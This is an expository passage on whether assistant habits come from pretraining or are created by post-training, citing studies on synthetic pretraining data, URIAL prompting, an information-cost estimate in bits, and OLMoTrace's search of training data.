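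Pretraining alone can produce assistant behavior. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model that was pretrained on synthetic text containing instructions and answer formats, and could answer multiple-choice questions without post-training. Two otherwise identical models, one pretrained on Wikipedia and the other on web documents, could not give a valid answer before post-training. Whether a base model can be prompted to act as an assistant can thus depend on whether someone added assistant text to its pretraining data.

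### What selection explains

Selection explains why a few examples can change a model's style quickly, and why base models can predict most of an assistant's text. It also fits defaults that were probably common before post-training, such as comparing time to a river. It does not explain why one pattern is selected over another. In *Echo Chamber*, the pretraining data contained every candidate pattern, but which one was selected also depended on the model's size and the proportions of the data.

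The opposing view, that post-training creates habits of its own, better explains the anchor spans and the differences between assistants made from one base model. It explains URIAL's success less well, since the prompt produced many of the same habits without changing the parameters.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as selection. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so almost any habit can be described as something the base model could already do. It is more useful to ask how much post-training had to raise the habit's probability. Increasing a response's probability from *p* to nearly 1 takes about log₂(1/p) bits of information, which is about 1.3 bits for a response the base model already gives 40% of the time and about 13 bits for one it gives once in 10,000 answers.

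Measuring this requires a base model with little assistant text in its training data, or at least data that researchers can search. *OLMoTrace* (2025) searches the full training data of the OLMo models for text that matches passages in an answer. For the largest OLMo-2 assistant, that data contains 4.6 trillion tokens, of which only 1.6 billion come from post-training. If an anchor span matched several post-training examples and nothing earlier, it would be hard to attribute to pretraining. The match wouldn't prove that those examples caused the repetition, but researchers could start by removing them and retraining the model.
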